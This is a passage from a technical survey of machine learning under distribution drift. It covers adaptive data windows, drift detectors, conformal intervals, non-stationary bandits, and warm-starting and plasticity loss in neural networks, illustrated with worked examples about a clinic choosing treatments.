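The same tradeoff applies to a learner that chooses a classifier from a family with VC dimension ν. Its noise is of order √(ν/r), so the best window is of order (ν/Δ²)^(1/3) and the excess error is of order (νΔ)^(1/3). If the VC dimension is eight times as large, the best window is twice as long and the excess error doubles. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) traces this rate to work from the 1990s, which also proved that no method can improve on it by more than a constant factor if the only limit on the drift is Δ per step.

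Records from before a sudden change can improve an estimate even though they bias it. Suppose the cure rate dropped by 5 percentage points 25 patients ago. An estimate from the 25 new outcomes alone has noise of up to 0.20. Adding 100 old outcomes lowers that limit to 0.09. It also introduces a bias of 0.8 · 0.05 = 0.04, since 80% of the records are now old, so the total error is at most 0.13.

### When outcomes are less noisy

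The cube root comes from noise that shrinks like 1/√r. Learning is faster if outcomes involve no chance. Suppose every patient above some age needs hospital care and nobody below it does. With r patients spread evenly over all ages, the clinic can locate the cutoff to within about 1/r of the age range. Balancing 1/r against Δ · r gives a window of 1/√Δ, or 45 patients for Δ = 0.0005, and an error of order √Δ. Ignoring constants, the error is 0.02 instead of 0.08.

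Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, proved that the square-root rate still holds when each label is wrong with probability at most η, where η is below one half. Because the method that achieves this rate may take exponentially long to run, they looked for a fast method for half-spaces, which are classifiers that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a cutoff.

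Their algorithm works in blocks of about Δ^(−2/3) records, up to a logarithmic factor. It uses the first half of each block to adjust the weights step by step, and the second half to pick the best of the classifiers this produced. The error is at most about η + Δ^(1/3)/γ, again with a cube root of Δ, where η is the highest noise rate and γ (here not the transfer exponent) is the smallest distance between any input and the boundary. The algorithm must be given Δ, η and γ in advance, and its error bound is never below η. If 30 percent of labels are wrong for one rare kind of patient and almost none for the others, the bound is still at least 30 percent.

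Ma and colleagues also give evidence that fast algorithms cannot beat the cube root. They show this for one broad class of fast methods, even when each label is wrong with probability one third. Extending the result to all fast algorithms depends on an unproved conjecture.

### Growing the window until the data disagree

The best window depends on Δ, which the clinic doesn't know. It can't measure the distance between today's distribution and an older one either, because it has only one patient from today. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm chooses a window without estimating the drift:

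1. Start with the most recent record, r = 1.
2. Compare the last r records with the last 2r.
3. If the two disagree by no more than noise allows, double r and repeat.
4. Otherwise stop and use the last r records.

The comparison works because doubling the window lowers the noise by a known amount and raises the drift error by at most the distance between the two windows' distributions. Both windows hold at least r records, so the algorithm can estimate that distance with an error of order 1/√r.

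Suppose A's cure rate fell from 80 to 40 percent 200 patients ago, and the algorithm doubles its window from the last r patients to the last 2r if the cure rates in the two windows differ by at most 2/√r. The cure rate is about 40 percent over the last 128 patients and about 49 percent over the last 256. The gap of 9 points is below the limit of 18, so the window grows to 256. The cure rate over the last 512 is about 64 percent, and the gap of about 16 points exceeds the limit of 12.5. The algorithm therefore stops at 256, a window that includes 56 patients from before the drop.

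Write D_r for the largest distance between today's distribution and any of the last r. With high probability, the excess error of the resulting classifier is at most a constant times

min over r of [ √(ν/r) + D_r ],

plus a term that grows only with the logarithm of a logarithm of the window. An oracle that knew the drift could choose the best r in this expression, so the algorithm matches it up to the constant. Mazzetto and Upfal also proved a lower bound of the same form. For any sequence of values D_r, and any method, there is some pattern of drift for which the error is at least a constant fraction of this minimum, with a probability of at least 1/8.

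A method that doesn't rely on Δ can have a much better guarantee than the cube root. If there is no drift, its window grows to cover at least half the history and its error keeps shrinking, whereas a method that fixed its window in advance from a cautious bound on Δ would stay at (νΔ)^(1/3). The adaptive method also improves on the cube root if the distribution moves back and forth by Δ at every step, because D_r then never exceeds Δ.

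The guarantee requires independent records and a known bound on the noise. The algorithm must also compute the distance between two windows, which is the largest difference in error between them for any classifier in the family. For most families this takes one training run on the last 2r records, after flipping the labels of the newer half. If the relation has changed, some classifier does better than chance on these records overall, but if nothing has changed, none does, because a classifier that fits the older half must fail on the flipped half. Finding the best classifier exactly can be very slow for many families, and an approximation weakens the guarantee.

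The constants are large here too. For a single cure rate, with standard noise bounds and a 5 percent chance of failure, the tolerance in the proof is about 16/√r. The estimates from two nested windows can never differ by more than 0.5, so the algorithm could not stop before r = 2,048, even though the best window in the example was 100. A clinic would need a smaller tolerance than the one in the proof.

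### Ignoring changes that do no harm

Mazzetto and Upfal's distance can also be large under pure covariate shift. In the earlier example with patient types A and B, if the share of type B rises from 10 to 90 percent and the relation stays the same, the error of the rule "everyone needs hospital care" falls from 90 to 10 percent, so the distance is at least 0.8. The algorithm would drop the old records even though they are all still correct.

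Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, compare the fitted models instead. They prefer the longer window, whose estimates are more stable, unless it does significantly worse on recent data. For each candidate window k, the method fits a model to the last k records and compares its error on every shorter window i with the error of the model fitted to window i. If the first error exceeds the second by more than a threshold for any i, the method rejects k. It uses the longest remaining window.

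The one-number and two-number models are again each fitted to 1,000 old patients and 100 new ones. The two-number model predicts the new patients as well as a model fitted to them alone, so the method keeps the old records. For the one-number model, the method drops the old records because they pull the model far from the right value for the new patients. The same shift therefore shortens the window only for a model that it harms.

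The result depends on the threshold. Huang and Wang use a formula with constants that the user sets. Li, Lyu and Wang (2026), in *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting*, calculate the threshold from the data. They draw many random samples with replacement from the records in window i, refit the model to each sample, and record how much higher each refitted model's loss on window i is than the original model's. The threshold is the 90th percentile of these differences. Without drift, a single comparison between window i and a much longer window then wrongly rejects the longer window about 10 percent of the time. The method makes many overlapping comparisons, so its overall rate of wrong rejections is unknown.

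In a simulation with a single jump halfway through 2,000 days, the method's total excess loss was 5.0, compared with 7.8 for a fixed window of 250 days and 35.4 for using all the data. When the average instead drifted slowly at random, the 250-day window was slightly better, at 4.9 against 5.4. Huang and Wang's version did much worse in both simulations (20.4 and 24.9), possibly in part because of the constant, which Li and colleagues set to 0.5 for the simulations and to 0.05 for real data, where the gap was small.

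The real data are the daily losses of the S&P 500 from 2005 to 2025. The task was to forecast two risk measures, a loss that the index exceeds on only a small share of days and the average loss on those days. The table shows the average forecast loss, where lower is better.

| Period | Threshold from data | Preset threshold | 250 days | 750 days | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2025 | 2.26 | 2.31 | 2.36 | 2.42 | 2.44 |
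| 2008 financial crisis | 3.25 | 3.19 | 3.66 | 4.04 | 4.18 |
| COVID-19 pandemic | 4.05 | 3.88 | 4.18 | 4.22 | 4.14 |
| 2025 tariffs | 2.31 | 2.39 | 2.39 | 2.30 | 2.33 |

Over the whole period, Li and colleagues' method had a loss 4 percent lower than that of the 250-day window. The gain was largest in the 2008 crisis, at 11 percent, though Huang and Wang's version did even better then. In the 2025 episode, the 750-day window did best by a small margin. Li and colleagues give no margins of error for these averages, and the differences in the last row are too small to mean much.

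### Several sources, several windows

A network of clinics may need more than one window. If resistance spreads quickly in one city and hardly at all in another, a short window discards useful records from the second city, while a long one keeps outdated records from the first. *Beyond Aggregate Drift* (Dorn, Vishovan and colleagues, 2026) gives each source its own window. The best length grows with the square root of the source's noise variance divided by its drift. If one clinic drifts four times as fast as another that is otherwise alike, its window is half as long.

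In Dorn and colleagues' bound, a source that doesn't drift adds nothing to the lasting error, because its window can cover its whole history. If such a source accounts for seven eighths of the combined noise variance, separate windows halve the bound. In tests on temperature data, separate windows reduced the error by 51 percent compared with the common window that theory recommends, and by 52 percent compared with a tuned common window. The gain shrank when the sources drifted at similar speeds, and Dorn and colleagues don't claim that separate windows are always better.

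### Which model is best now

Choosing between models raises the same window problem, since the model with lower error last year may not be the better one today. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, estimate a model's current error by averaging its past errors over a rolling window. For each window, they compute a noise term from the observed variance and estimate the bias as the largest gap between that window's average and any shorter window's, after subtracting the noise in both. They then pick the window with the smallest sum of noise and bias. Up to logarithmic factors, this does as well as the best window in hindsight, and under steady drift it achieves the cube-root rate without knowing Δ.

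To compare two models, the method uses the difference between their errors on each record. If a flu wave raises the error of both models by 5 points, a long window gives a wrong estimate of either model's current error, but it is still good for choosing between them because the difference hasn't changed. With more than two models, the method runs a knockout tournament, which takes one fewer comparison than there are models.

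Han and colleagues tested this on two real streams. In the first, the task was to estimate the share of deep learning papers among 118,883 machine learning preprints over 200 weeks, and the candidate models were averages over windows of different lengths. In the second, the candidates predicted the prices of 211,432 apartments sold in Dubai over 192 months. They compared their adaptive window with fixed validation windows:

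| Validation window | Preprints, excess error (× 1,000) | Apartments, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 1 period | 6.7 | 0.071 |
| 4 periods | 4.5 | 0.069 |
| 16 periods | 2.4 | 0.071 |
| 64 periods | 1.7 | 0.091 |
| 256 periods | 1.9 | 0.095 |

The adaptive window's error was higher than the best fixed window's on both streams, by no more than 3 percent on apartments and by about 40 percent on preprints. But the fixed window that was best on preprints was about 30 percent worse than the best on apartments, and the one that was best on apartments had more than twice the best error on preprints. A fixed window of 16 periods did exactly as well as the adaptive one on both streams, but nobody could have known in advance to choose it. The experiments also set to zero a constant that represents the range of possible errors in the theory, so the guarantee doesn't cover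 the version tested.

All these methods use an unbroken window of data ending today. Han and colleagues mention seasonal patterns as an open problem. In January, last January's flu patients may be more informative than last October's, but a window that includes them must also include everything in between.

### Waiting for an alarm

With a drift detector, the learner instead keeps its model until a statistical test signals a change, then retrains on recent records. ADWIN, a widely used detector from 2007, keeps a window of the model's recent errors. After each new record, it checks whether the average error differs between an older and a newer part of the window by more than chance would explain. The window grows while the errors are stable and shrinks after an alarm.

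Detectors that track errors miss changes that leave the average error the same. Suppose a model is wrong about 20 percent of older patients and 10 percent of younger ones, and each group makes up half of all patients. If drift swaps these rates, the relation has changed for both groups, but the average error is still 15 percent. Detectors that compare only the inputs miss pure concept drift, and they can raise an alarm over a covariate shift that doesn't harm the model.

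*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) compares 15 methods on six artificial streams and two real ones. Eleven attach a detector to a single model, and four are ensembles, which combine many models and add, drop or reweight them over time. Methods are scored by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. With decision trees as the models, the 11 detectors averaged between 0.58 and 0.69 on sudden changes and between 0.58 and 0.60 on gradual ones. The best ensemble, an adaptive random forest, averaged 0.94 on both. On the two real streams, another ensemble led with 0.88, and the adaptive forest scored 0.73.

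These results favor ensembles, but they don't measure what detection contributes. A forest usually beats a single tree even without drift, and the comparison includes no tree without a detector. Khan and Sadaoui used a window of only 50 records, so the retrained trees may have had little to learn from. Their scores on the real streams are nearly identical in every column for two different families of detectors. This may be a copying error, so the artificial streams are better evidence.

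How a benchmark counts alarms also affects how detectors rank. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) counts an alarm as correct if it comes within a set number of records after the change. It counts further alarms in that period as repeats rather than false alarms, so that a detector isn't penalized for reacting twice to a real change. Cerqueira and colleagues warn against judging detectors by delay alone, because the average leaves out missed changes. A detector that finds one change in ten after 20 records has a shorter average delay than one that finds all ten after 100.

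The hardest problem is setting the alarm threshold. Researchers often choose a value that gives few false alarms on a shuffled stream, which has no drift. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* set thresholds this way, with a target of false alarms in 5 percent of runs. On the same real streams in their original order, with no change inserted, the detectors raised alarms in 68 to 99 percent of runs. Some of these alarms came from dependence between neighboring records, and others from drift already in the data. Raising the thresholds until the alarms stopped left the detectors almost unable to find the changes the researchers inserted. An alarm on a real stream is therefore weak evidence that the relation has changed in a way that matters, and a detector's score on shuffled data is likely to be too favorable.

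### Prediction intervals under drift

Some learners predict an interval instead of a single value, such as a range that should contain a patient's blood pressure next month with 90 percent probability. Conformal prediction builds such intervals from any model. It finds the margin that 90 percent of the model's past errors stay within, then adds that margin on both sides of the new prediction. The coverage, or the probability that the interval contains the outcome, is at least 90 percent if old and new patients come from the same distribution. Under drift, the margin from past errors may be too small or too large.

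Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, corrects the margin q after every patient:

q_(t+1) = q_t + η · (miss_t − α).

Here miss_t is 1 if the interval missed the outcome and 0 otherwise, α is the target miss rate of 0.1, and η is now a step size. With η = 1, the margin widens by 0.9 points after each miss and narrows by 0.1 after each hit, so it is steady only if one interval in ten misses. Adding up all the steps over T patients gives

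(share of misses) − α = (q_(T+1) − q_1) / (η · T).

If the model's errors never exceed 50 points, the margin can't move by much more than 50 points in total. The share of misses is therefore within about 5 percentage points of 10 percent after 1,000 patients, and within about half a percentage point after 10,000. This holds for any data, however the distribution drifts.

However, long-run coverage is a weak guarantee, as Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) point out in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*. A method could give nine patients in ten an interval that includes every possible value and give the tenth an empty interval. Its long-run coverage would be exactly 90 percent, but its intervals would be useless. Liang and colleagues therefore score a method by adding up, over all patients, the gap between 90 percent and the actual coverage at that moment, given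 the data so far. The useless method has a gap of 10 points for nine patients and 90 points for the tenth, an average of 18 points per patient.

The DriftOCP algorithm works in rounds of 3, 9, 27 patients and so on. In each round, it uses the margin that would have given 90 percent coverage in the previous one. After every outcome, it checks all stretches of the current round that end with the latest patient. If coverage in any stretch is too far from 90 percent, it goes back to short rounds. It has to check every stretch because errors in opposite directions can cancel. If coverage is 97 percent for 100 patients and 83 percent for the next 100, the average is 90 percent, even though coverage was too low for the second 100.

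For N sudden changes among T patients, the total gap is at most of order

√((N + 1) · T),

and for smooth drift it is at most of order

√T + V^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

where V is the total distance that the distribution of the model's errors travels. Both leave out logarithms. The first rate follows from learning the margin afresh in each stable stretch. After t patients the gap is about 1/√t, which adds up to about √L over a stretch of length L, and N + 1 stretches of equal length give the formula. In the second, the gap per patient is about (V/T)^(1/3), the cube root of the average drift, as with windows. Liang and colleagues proved that no method that sets its margin from past errors can improve on either rate, apart from logarithms.

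With 10,000 patients, the average coverage gap is of order 1 percentage point if the distribution of errors never changes and 2 points if it changes suddenly three times. If the distribution instead moves by 0.0005 per patient, the gap is about 9 points, ignoring constants. Slow, continual drift can therefore reduce coverage far more than a few large jumps.

Only drift in the model's errors counts toward V. If the clinic's patients get older but the model is equally accurate for all ages, V is zero and the intervals keep their coverage. But the thresholds in the proof are too cautious for practice. The algorithm could not raise its first alarm before about patient 17,000, even if every interval missed. Until then, it adapts only by recalculating the margin at the start of each round.

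That version assumes a model trained on separate data. A second version keeps training the model on the stream. It fits the model to all records before the current round, including those from before a change, but sets the margin using only the previous round. The rates are similar if replacing a single training record changes the model's predictions only slightly. Outdated records can still make the model less accurate and its intervals wider, and this measure of regret doesn't count width.

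## Decisions that must be relearned when rewards change

Suppose treatment A cures 50 percent of patients and B cures 60 percent. After enough patients, the clinic drops A. A year later the manufacturer improves A so that it would cure 80 percent, while B still cures 60 percent. The clinic's records show no sign of the change because it no longer uses A, and it cures 20 fewer of every 100 patients than it could for as long as it stays with B. A learner with full information would have observed A's improvement, but a bandit observes only the treatments it still uses, so shortening the window of past data it learns from doesn't help.

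Under pure covariate shift, a treatment that is worse for 80-year-olds stays worse for them however many arrive, so Suk and Kpotufe's self-tuning learner can safely drop treatments permanently.

They estimate that the learner tolerates a change in rewards if, at every input, expected outcomes change by much less than 1/√m, where m is the number of old patients in the bin the learner was using there. A change that small is lost in the noise, so the learner cannot yet have dropped a treatment that is about to become the best. In the earlier age example, the 97-year-old's bin held 156 old patients and the 28-year-old's about 1,130, so the limits are about 8 and 3 percentage points, ignoring constants. With more old data, the learner tolerates less change, because it has dropped treatments over smaller differences in outcomes.

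### Regret against a moving best treatment

Dynamic regret adds up each patient's expected loss compared with whichever treatment is best at that moment.

With K treatments and no changes, the best possible regret over T patients is of order √(KT). If there are L changes, evenly spaced, each of the L + 1 stable stretches is a new bandit problem with T/(L + 1) patients. Adding up the regret over the stretches gives

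√(K · (L + 1) · T).

For two treatments and 10,000 patients, this comes to 141 lost cures if the cure rates never change, 283 if they change three times and 1,414 if they change 99 times. No method can do better in general, even if it knows the number of changes.

A second bound uses the total variation V, which adds up the largest change in any treatment's expected outcome at each step. The regret is of order (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √(KT). If the outcomes drift by 0.0005 per patient, V is 0.0005 · T, and with two treatments the regret is about 0.1 per patient, however long the clinic runs. The regret per patient grows with the cube root of the drift rate, as the error does for prediction with windows.

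By 2002, some methods achieved regret of order √(KLT), but they needed to know the number of changes, L, in advance. *Adaptively Tracking the Best Bandit Arm* (Auer, Gajane and Ortner, 2019) gave the first optimal guarantee, up to a logarithmic factor, for an algorithm that doesn't need L. *Achieving Optimal Dynamic Regret for Non-stationary Bandits without Prior Information* (Auer, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares it with an algorithm by Yifang Chen and colleagues that does the same for contextual bandits. The contextual guarantee counts any change in the joint distribution of inputs and rewards, so a new nursing home that alters the mix of patients counts as a change even if every treatment works as before.

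### Testing dropped treatments again

AdSwitch, an algorithm by Auer and colleagues, drops treatments that look worse but occasionally tries them again. To become the best, a dropped treatment has to improve by more than the amount it trailed by when the clinic dropped it. Detecting a change of size c takes about 1/c² results, so small changes take more results to detect than large ones, but missing them does less harm.

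For each size c at least as large as the gap, the algorithm starts a check with probability about c · √(ℓ/T) per patient, where ℓ is the number of times it has started learning from scratch, including the first. If a check finds a change, the algorithm starts learning from scratch again with all treatments. With high probability it raises no false alarms, so ℓ is at most L + 1, and the algorithm can use ℓ in place of L, the unknown number of changes.

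Suppose A cures 35 percent and B 60 percent, a gap of 0.25, and T is 10,000. During the first episode, ignoring constants and logarithms, the schedule is:

| Change sought | One check about every | Patients given A per check | Cures lost per check | Cures lost over 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 400 patients | 16 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 200 patients | 4 | 1 | 50 |

If A never improves, checking it loses the clinic 150 cures with no benefit. If A's cure rate rises to 85 percent halfway through, a check starts within about 130 patients on average, and the clinic loses about 33 cures before then. Without checks, it would lose 1,250.

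The same arithmetic gives the general bound. Checks for a change of size c use a share of about √(ℓ/T)/c of the patients and add at most c regret for each, so over T patients they add at most √(ℓT). A change of size c goes unnoticed for about √(T/ℓ)/c patients and adds at most c regret for each, or √(T/ℓ) in total. Summing this over L changes gives about 2√(LT), the same order as the regret that no method can avoid.

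The tries in a check have to be consecutive. If the clinic spread 16 tries of A evenly over 400 patients, only about four of them would fall within an improvement that lasted 100 patients, too few to detect it. A block of 16 has roughly one chance in five of falling entirely within those 100 patients.

The logarithms matter in practice. For c = 0.25, the version for any number of treatments needs 2 log T/c² = 295 results per check instead of 16. It also tests for changes as small as a sixteenth of the gap.

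In 2021 Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo generalized scheduled retesting into MASTER, a procedure that works with many existing learning algorithms. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, describe how it works. MASTER divides time into blocks and, inside each block, starts fresh copies of the chosen algorithm at random times and for various lengths. A block of 1,024 patients would contain about four copies of length 64. At any moment, the shortest active copy makes the decisions while the others pause. A fresh copy has not ruled out any treatment, so it tries them all again. MASTER restarts if a copy earns clearly more than earlier estimates of the best possible reward, or if rewards since the start of the block fall clearly short of those estimates. For bandits and several more general problems, its regret is of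 order √(LT), up to logarithms, and it does not need to know L.

### Changes that make every treatment costly

L counts changes that don't matter, such as a flu season that lowers the cure rates of both treatments equally. V has the same weakness. Suk and Kpotufe (2022), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, count a change only when there is no longer any treatment that the clinic could safely have kept using. A treatment becomes unsafe if, over some run of n patients, always using it would have lost at least

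√(K · n)

compared with the best treatment at each moment. This is about what a learner loses anyway while finding the best of K treatments. A significant shift occurs when every treatment has become unsafe at some point since the last such shift.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 patients and two treatments, A and B. Both cure rates rise or fall together by 10 points every 100 patients, which makes 99 changes. B leads by 10 points until patient 6,000, except between patients 3,000 and 3,100, when A leads by 10 points. From patient 6,000 onwards, A leads by 20 points.

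A becomes unsafe after 200 patients, when its loss of 0.1 · 200 = 20 reaches √(2 · 200) = 20. B loses 10 during A's good spell, less than the limit of √(2 · 100) ≈ 14, so it stays safe. After patient 6,000, B's loss reaches the limit within 50 patients, since 0.2 · 50 = √(2 · 50) = 10. So the only significant shift comes at about patient 6,050.

| What counts as a change | Number of changes | Regret rate, √(K · (number + 1) · T) |
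|---|---|---|
| Any change in a cure rate | 99 | 1,414 |
| A different treatment becomes best | 3 | 283 |
| Significant shift | 1 | 200 |

The first rate is useless here, because giving every patient the worse treatment would lose only 1,400 cures. The main term of the bound in V is about 1,260, which is little better.

Suk and Kpotufe's algorithm, META, achieves the rate in the last row up to logarithms, without knowing when or how often significant shifts happen. It tracks the total difference in outcomes between pairs of treatments instead of each treatment's cure rate, so a flu season doesn't trigger a restart. It also schedules replays that bring all treatments back into use for up to m patients. A replay of length m starts with probability 1/√(m · s), where s is the number of patients since the last restart. Each replay adds at most about √m to the regret, so replays of any given length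 add about 1/√s in expectation at patient s, which sums to about 2√T. META restarts when it has ruled out every treatment.

The guarantee includes a factor of log³ T, which is about 780 for 10,000 patients, so it is uninformative at the scale of the example. Even if the constant in META's threshold for dropping a treatment were 1, detecting B's decline would take about 4,200 patients in one unbroken replay, but only 4,000 arrive after the decline.

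Suk and Kpotufe also assume that the changes don't depend on what the learner does. This assumption fails if bacteria become resistant because the clinic keeps prescribing A.

### Changes near the patients who actually arrive

In a contextual bandit, a change may affect only some inputs. If B stops working for children and the clinic treats only adults, the clinic has nothing to relearn. Suk and Kpotufe (2023), in *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Nonparametric Contextual Bandits*, therefore check for unsafe treatments only in bins that contain an arriving patient. A treatment is unsafe in a bin of width r if its total loss over n patients in that bin reaches

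√(K · n) + r · n.

The extra term allows for differences between patients in the same bin. An experienced significant shift occurs when a patient arrives for whom every treatment has become unsafe. A change that reverses before the next such patient arrives doesn't count.

Accounting for age makes shifts slower to detect. If A becomes 20 points better than B at all ages, B first becomes unsafe in 5-year age bins, once a bin has about 106 patients. With ages spread evenly over 80 years, that takes about 1,700 patients in total, compared with 50 when the clinic ignores age.

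For d input dimensions, L changes and T patients, the minimax regret is of order (L + 1)^(1/(2+d)) · T^((1+d)/(2+d)), which reduces to √((L + 1) · T) when d = 0. The bounds for Chen and colleagues' algorithm and for MASTER have √L in place of the first factor. With one input, 99 changes and 10,000 patients, the minimax rate is about 2,200 and these bounds give about 4,600, ignoring constants. Those methods schedule replays at a rate that suits problems without this kind of smoothness. Suk and Kpotufe's schedule reaches the minimax rate up to logarithmic factors, with L replaced by the number of experienced significant shifts.

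The theorem assumes that inputs are spread nearly evenly over the whole space, so it doesn't apply to the thin coverage that the transfer exponent measures. The algorithm also restarts everywhere as soon as one bin has no safe treatment left. A shift among 80-year-olds therefore makes the clinic relearn what works for 30-year-olds, even though the 30-year-olds' records are still correct. Running a separate learner in each narrow bin would avoid this, but Suk and Kpotufe point out that narrow bins collect too few patients to reveal shifts in quick succession. They leave open whether one method can handle both shifts confined to one group and shifts in quick succession.

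### Continuous doses and endless new options

Retesting takes more trials when the learner chooses from a continuous range, such as the dose of a drug. *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits* (Nguyen, Gaucher and Vernade, 2025) studies this case without inputs and assumes that similar doses have similar effects. For T patients, the usual approach would divide the range into about T^(1/3) doses, or 22 for 10,000 patients. Detecting a change of 0.2 in reward would then take about 22/0.2² = 550 patients.

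Their algorithm runs replays at several levels of detail. A replay with 4 dose ranges lasts for 64 patients and one with 8 ranges lasts for 512, and each result also updates the estimates for narrower ranges that contain the dose. Its regret is of order L̃^(1/3) · T^(2/3), where L̃ is the number of stretches between significant shifts, and this is the best possible rate up to logarithms. Nguyen and colleagues did not test how well the algorithm works in practice or how long it takes to run.

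Suk and Kim (2025), in *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits*, consider a learner that can always draw a new option at random, as a laboratory might from a huge library of compounds. Here only falling rewards make the problem harder. The learner knows that the best possible reward is 1, so it can measure its regret as the gap between its rewards and 1. If this regret grows faster than it would without changes, the learner draws a fresh set of options. It doesn't need to retest old options to see whether one has improved. The clinic in the opening example can't measure its regret this way, because it doesn't know that an 80 percent cure rate is possible. Suk and Kim's guarantee also holds when rewards respond to the learner's choices, as with resistance.

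An algorithm built to track changes may do badly compared with always giving the single treatment that is best over the whole period. *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses* (2026) gives a method that does well against both that treatment and the best treatment at each moment. With 10,000 patients and 100 stable stretches, its regret would be of order 100 against the first and 1,000 against the second. The method must be given the number of changes, and it works only if the outcomes aren't random.

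### What the simulations show

The strongest practical evidence is against MASTER. Its two tests compare differences between average rewards with a threshold, and those differences cannot exceed 1. Gerogiannis and colleagues proved that the threshold stays above 1 unless the number of rounds, T, is at least 1.24 billion, so MASTER cannot detect any change when T is smaller. With the settings that Wei and Luo proposed for two treatments, T must be at least 143 billion. The regret bound is larger than T, and therefore uninformative, up to about 4 × 10^14 rounds.

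Gerogiannis and colleagues also ran simulations with five arms, 100,000 rounds and 4,000 repetitions. MASTER never detected a change, and its regret was close to that of an algorithm that restarted at random in 5 percent of rounds. Methods that combine a standard bandit algorithm with a statistical change detector had the lowest regret. One of these detectors raised 8.3 alarms on average when there were 10 changes of 0.1 to 0.4, but only 1.2 when the worst arm became the best by a margin of at most 0.05.

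Two of the detector-based methods did no scheduled retesting and often outperformed the one that did, but this is weak evidence against retesting. In the setting with large changes, several arms often changed at once, so the learner could detect the change from the arm it was already using. In the other setting, the change was hidden in an arm that had looked worst, but missing it did little harm. Neither setting focuses on the case in the opening example, a large improvement in a treatment that the learner has given up on.

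Suk and Kim's experiments are also artificial. Each option's expected reward fell by 1/t in round t, and both of their algorithms had lower regret than two earlier methods. For one algorithm, they left out a logarithmic factor that the theory requires, because the results were more stable without it.

Historical records are of limited use for testing these methods, because they don't show what a dropped treatment would have achieved later. A realistic test would need a simulator fitted to data, as in the study of car loans, or a live trial that keeps giving some patients a treatment that looks worse. The experiments on changing rewards described here use neither.

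## What early training leaves in a neural network

Even if the clinic trains only on a window of recent records, older records can still affect a neural network. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from small random weights and adjusts them to reduce the error. If the clinic keeps training the same network, training starts instead from the weights learned from old patients, which can save time but can also do harm.

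### Warm starting

Warm starting means beginning a new round of training from the previous model's weights instead of from random ones. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, split a set of images at random into two halves, trained a network on the first half until it stopped improving, and then trained it on all the images. For comparison, they trained a network with random starting weights on all the images at once. The two networks fitted the training images about equally well, but the warm-started one usually did worse on images held out from training. The table shows accuracy on those images in percent, first for training from scratch and then for the warm start:

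| Model | CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 18 layers | 78.0 / 74.4 | 41.4 / 35.0 | 93.6 / 93.5 |
| Plain network, 3 layers | 39.4 / 36.1 | 11.6 / 9.9 | 76.7 / 69.4 |
| Logistic regression | 33.8 / 33.3 | 10.2 / 9.9 | 22.4 / 22.2 |

Early training does little lasting harm to logistic regression, a linear model, because its error surface has a single minimum and training reaches about the same place from any starting point. A neural network's error surface has many minima, so early training can affect where the network ends up.

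The loss of accuracy comes from the order in which the network received the images, not from covariate shift or concept drift, since both halves of the training set came from the same distribution. A few passes through the first half were enough to cause it. When Ash and Adams supplied the images 1,000 at a time, the accuracy gap between warm starting and retraining from scratch widened as the data grew. Some training settings closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting from scratch, and the final weights had little in common with the warm-start weights.

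Ash and Adams trace the problem partly to unequal gradients. The network already fits the old images, so they produce small gradients, while the new images produce large ones. Their remedy, shrink and perturb, makes all the weights smaller and adds some noise. *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022) writes it as

new starting weights = λ · (old weights) + γ · (fresh random weights),

where λ and γ lie between 0 and 1. A pure warm start has λ = 1 and γ = 0, and a fresh start has λ = 0 and γ = 1.

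In a simple network with L layers, shrinking the weights by a factor λ multiplies every class score by λ^L. With three layers and λ = 0.6, that factor is 0.216. If there are two classes and their scores differ by 5, the network's confidence in the higher-scoring class falls from 99.3 to about 75 percent, but its prediction stays the same. The old images then produce large gradients again. In the test that added 1,000 images at a time, λ = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as retraining from scratch in much less time. An ordinary penalty on large weights did not reach that accuracy.

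### Networks that stop learning

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained networks on long sequences of tasks and found that the networks became worse at learning new ones. This loss of plasticity differs from forgetting, which is a decline on old tasks. In one sequence, Continual ImageNet, each task is to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. The network trains on 1,200 images, is tested on 200 others, and keeps its weights when it moves on to the next pair. Later tasks are no harder than earlier ones. The networks reached up to 88 percent accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did worse than a linear model or only slightly better.

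Dohare and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet to recognize 5 kinds of object, then 10, and so on up to 100, keeping all the earlier images in its training data. At each stage, they compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same images. The older network was better at first, but it fell behind after 40 kinds, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5 percent lower.

Researchers use "plasticity" to mean either the ability to fit training data or the ability to do well on new data after training. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say that a network has lost plasticity if it can no longer reduce its training error as well as a fresh network. The warm-started networks had not lost plasticity in this sense, since they fitted their training images and did worse only on new ones. A remedy for one problem can fail for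 the other. The penalty on large weights did not fix warm starting, but it kept networks learning on Continual ImageNet for at least 5,000 tasks.

### The primacy bias

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, like a bandit learner, but its actions also affect which situations it meets next. Many agents store their experiences in a memory called a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly, so the oldest experiences get the most use. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents can fit these early experiences so closely that they learn poorly from later ones.

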